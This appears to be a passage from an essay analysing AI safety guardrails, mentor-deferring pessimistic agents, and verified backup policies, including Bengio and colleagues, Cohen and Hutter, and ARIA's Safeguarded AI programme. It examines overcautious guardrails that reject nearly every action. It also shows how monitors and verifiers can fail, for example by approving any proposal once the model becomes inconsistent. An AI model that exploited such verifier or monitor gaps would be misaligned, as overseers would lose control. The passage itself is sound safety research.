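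Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true risk for any action at any step. Their experiment started with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a guarantee with δ = 5% would need α below about 0.00005. The guardrail would then have to consider very improbable theories, which would make it more cautious.

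In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose one of ten options, each with a random reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the option exploded and the episode ended. Across 10,000 episodes per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 prevented nearly all explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

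Small risks also add up, as with the shield that permitted a 10% risk at each step. Bengio and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about a 93% chance of harm over 25 steps. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step.

### When every action is too risky

If the guardrail rejects every action, the episode ends. This is perfectly safe in the experiment, because nothing can explode after the agent has stopped. On a real machine, ending the episode means shutting down, and the guardrail never estimates how dangerous that is.

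Suppose C is 1%, and the agent estimates a 2% risk of a flood if it opens the drain and a 30% risk if it stops. The guardrail rejects opening the drain because 2% is above C, so the agent stops, even though it estimates that stopping is fifteen times as likely to cause a flood.

Designers could repair this by treating "stop" as one more action with its own estimate. If every estimate exceeds C, the agent would take the action with the lowest one, so here it would open the drain. C would then no longer limit risk and would only indicate when every action's estimate is too high. The action with the lowest estimate may also not be the safest, because the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory for each action and may exaggerate some risks more than others. Still, this seems better than using a fallback that nobody has assessed.

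Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour, an idea they take from an earlier paper.

### Handing the decision to a person

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that can ask a mentor to choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This value is Y, on a scale from 0 to 1.

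The agent also picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It asks the mentor if

X > Y + Z or Y = 0,

where Z is a random positive number. If X is 0.7, Y is 0.4 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15. The random element makes it ask more often when the mentor might do much better.

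Y = 0 means that for every policy, at least one credible model predicts the worst possible result. The agent then always asks, so it has something to do when it can't rule out disaster for any action, whereas Bengio and colleagues' guardrail ends the episode.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if the designers never thought of it. The probability that it never does so is at least

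1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true model. The number c compares this with the initial probability of a model that is identical until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, so the agent has to consider almost every model it can imagine. Following the mentor for a long period at the start would raise w and reduce the pessimism needed.

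They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple models. The true model must be among those the agent considers. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the mentor does, so the mentor must be trustworthy.

For a real agent, the person also has to answer in time. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres while someone thinks for five seconds, but in the tank with 60 litres, a person has 6 minutes before it is too late to open the drain. Asking is therefore a good response only if the agent can wait safely and the rest of the system waits too, as with approvals in software agents. If waiting is dangerous, the agent has to act before the answer arrives, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do.

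### Backups in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Several researchers hope to use verified backups for AI systems much more capable than a controller for a tank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against both. One of its examples is a driverless car that follows a rulebook in the situations its designers modelled. In other situations, a backup system has to meet only a smaller set of core safety requirements, and there may be several levels of backup. This is sensible because a backup with fewer requirements is easier to verify.

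*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, adds a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs. If they conflict, the AI is disabled or a trustworthy backup takes over. Another safeguard is to approve an AI system only for a limited period. If the verifier can't renew the approval before it expires, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. All of these responses depend on somebody having already found a safe way to stop.

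Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, called for a backup policy that would take over when verification of the main, high-performance policy failed. The backup would do the task less well but have stronger safety guarantees in a wider range of situations.

Dalrymple also proposed limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This definition of harm is reasonable for deciding whether the AI is to blame, but like the penalties for side effects, it always counts doing nothing as harmless.

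ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop the backup policy. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than expected, so many of the required abilities would probably appear without a dedicated team. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Backups remain in the plan as a possible application, in which engineers would verify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a single system.

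The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million of its £59 million budget on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. The programme ends in late 2027 and seems unlikely to produce much evidence about backups for physical machines by then.

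### A backup proved safe in the wrong model

Critics of these proposals object that a proof is about a model, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of them, Andrew Dickson, who argues that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The objection applies to backups as much as to the actions they replace. A proof that the tank is safe with the valve open is worthless if the drain is blocked, however carefully the verifier checked it.

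Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting the temperature. A proof that holds for every temperature below 50 then holds in the real world, as long as the limit is correct. This is a good reply when engineers know the limits, but the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer fallbacks they can prove safe. If the model allows for a blocked drain, opening the valve can no longer be proved safe at any level, and the agent again has no proved fallback.

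*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also relies on the monitor. In the tank, the water should fall by 3 litres a minute once the drain is open. If it rises by 5 litres instead, the monitor can detect the problem within about a minute. This helps only if the backup doesn't rely on opening the same drain, which would fail again for the same reason. A backup that closes a separate valve on the inflow can still work. Designers should therefore list the assumptions behind each proof and look for a backup that doesn't depend on the ones most likely to fail.

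When the monitor finds a contradiction, the verifier should also stop accepting proofs based on the old model. Suppose the model implies that the water is falling, and the agent adds its observation that the water is rising. Its theory is now inconsistent and can prove any statement, so the suggester could get any proposal approved. The switch to the backup therefore must not depend on a new proof from that theory.

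Many models give only probabilities, so an unusual observation doesn't strictly contradict them. Designers have to decide how surprising an observation must be before the backup takes over. If the monitor checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, it will interrupt the agent about once every three hours. A less sensitive monitor interrupts less often but leaves the agent relying on a wrong model for longer.

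*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple way to include the risk of a wrong model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Short periods between checks therefore help, provided the agent has a safe state to return to at the end of each period.

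The difficulty is knowing ε. Engineers can measure how often a familiar part fails, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, for which past failure rates are a poor guide. The paper defends formal models on the grounds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair comparison with other methods, and explicit assumptions are easier to question and monitor. But stating an assumption explicitly doesn't make a backup safe if the assumption is false.
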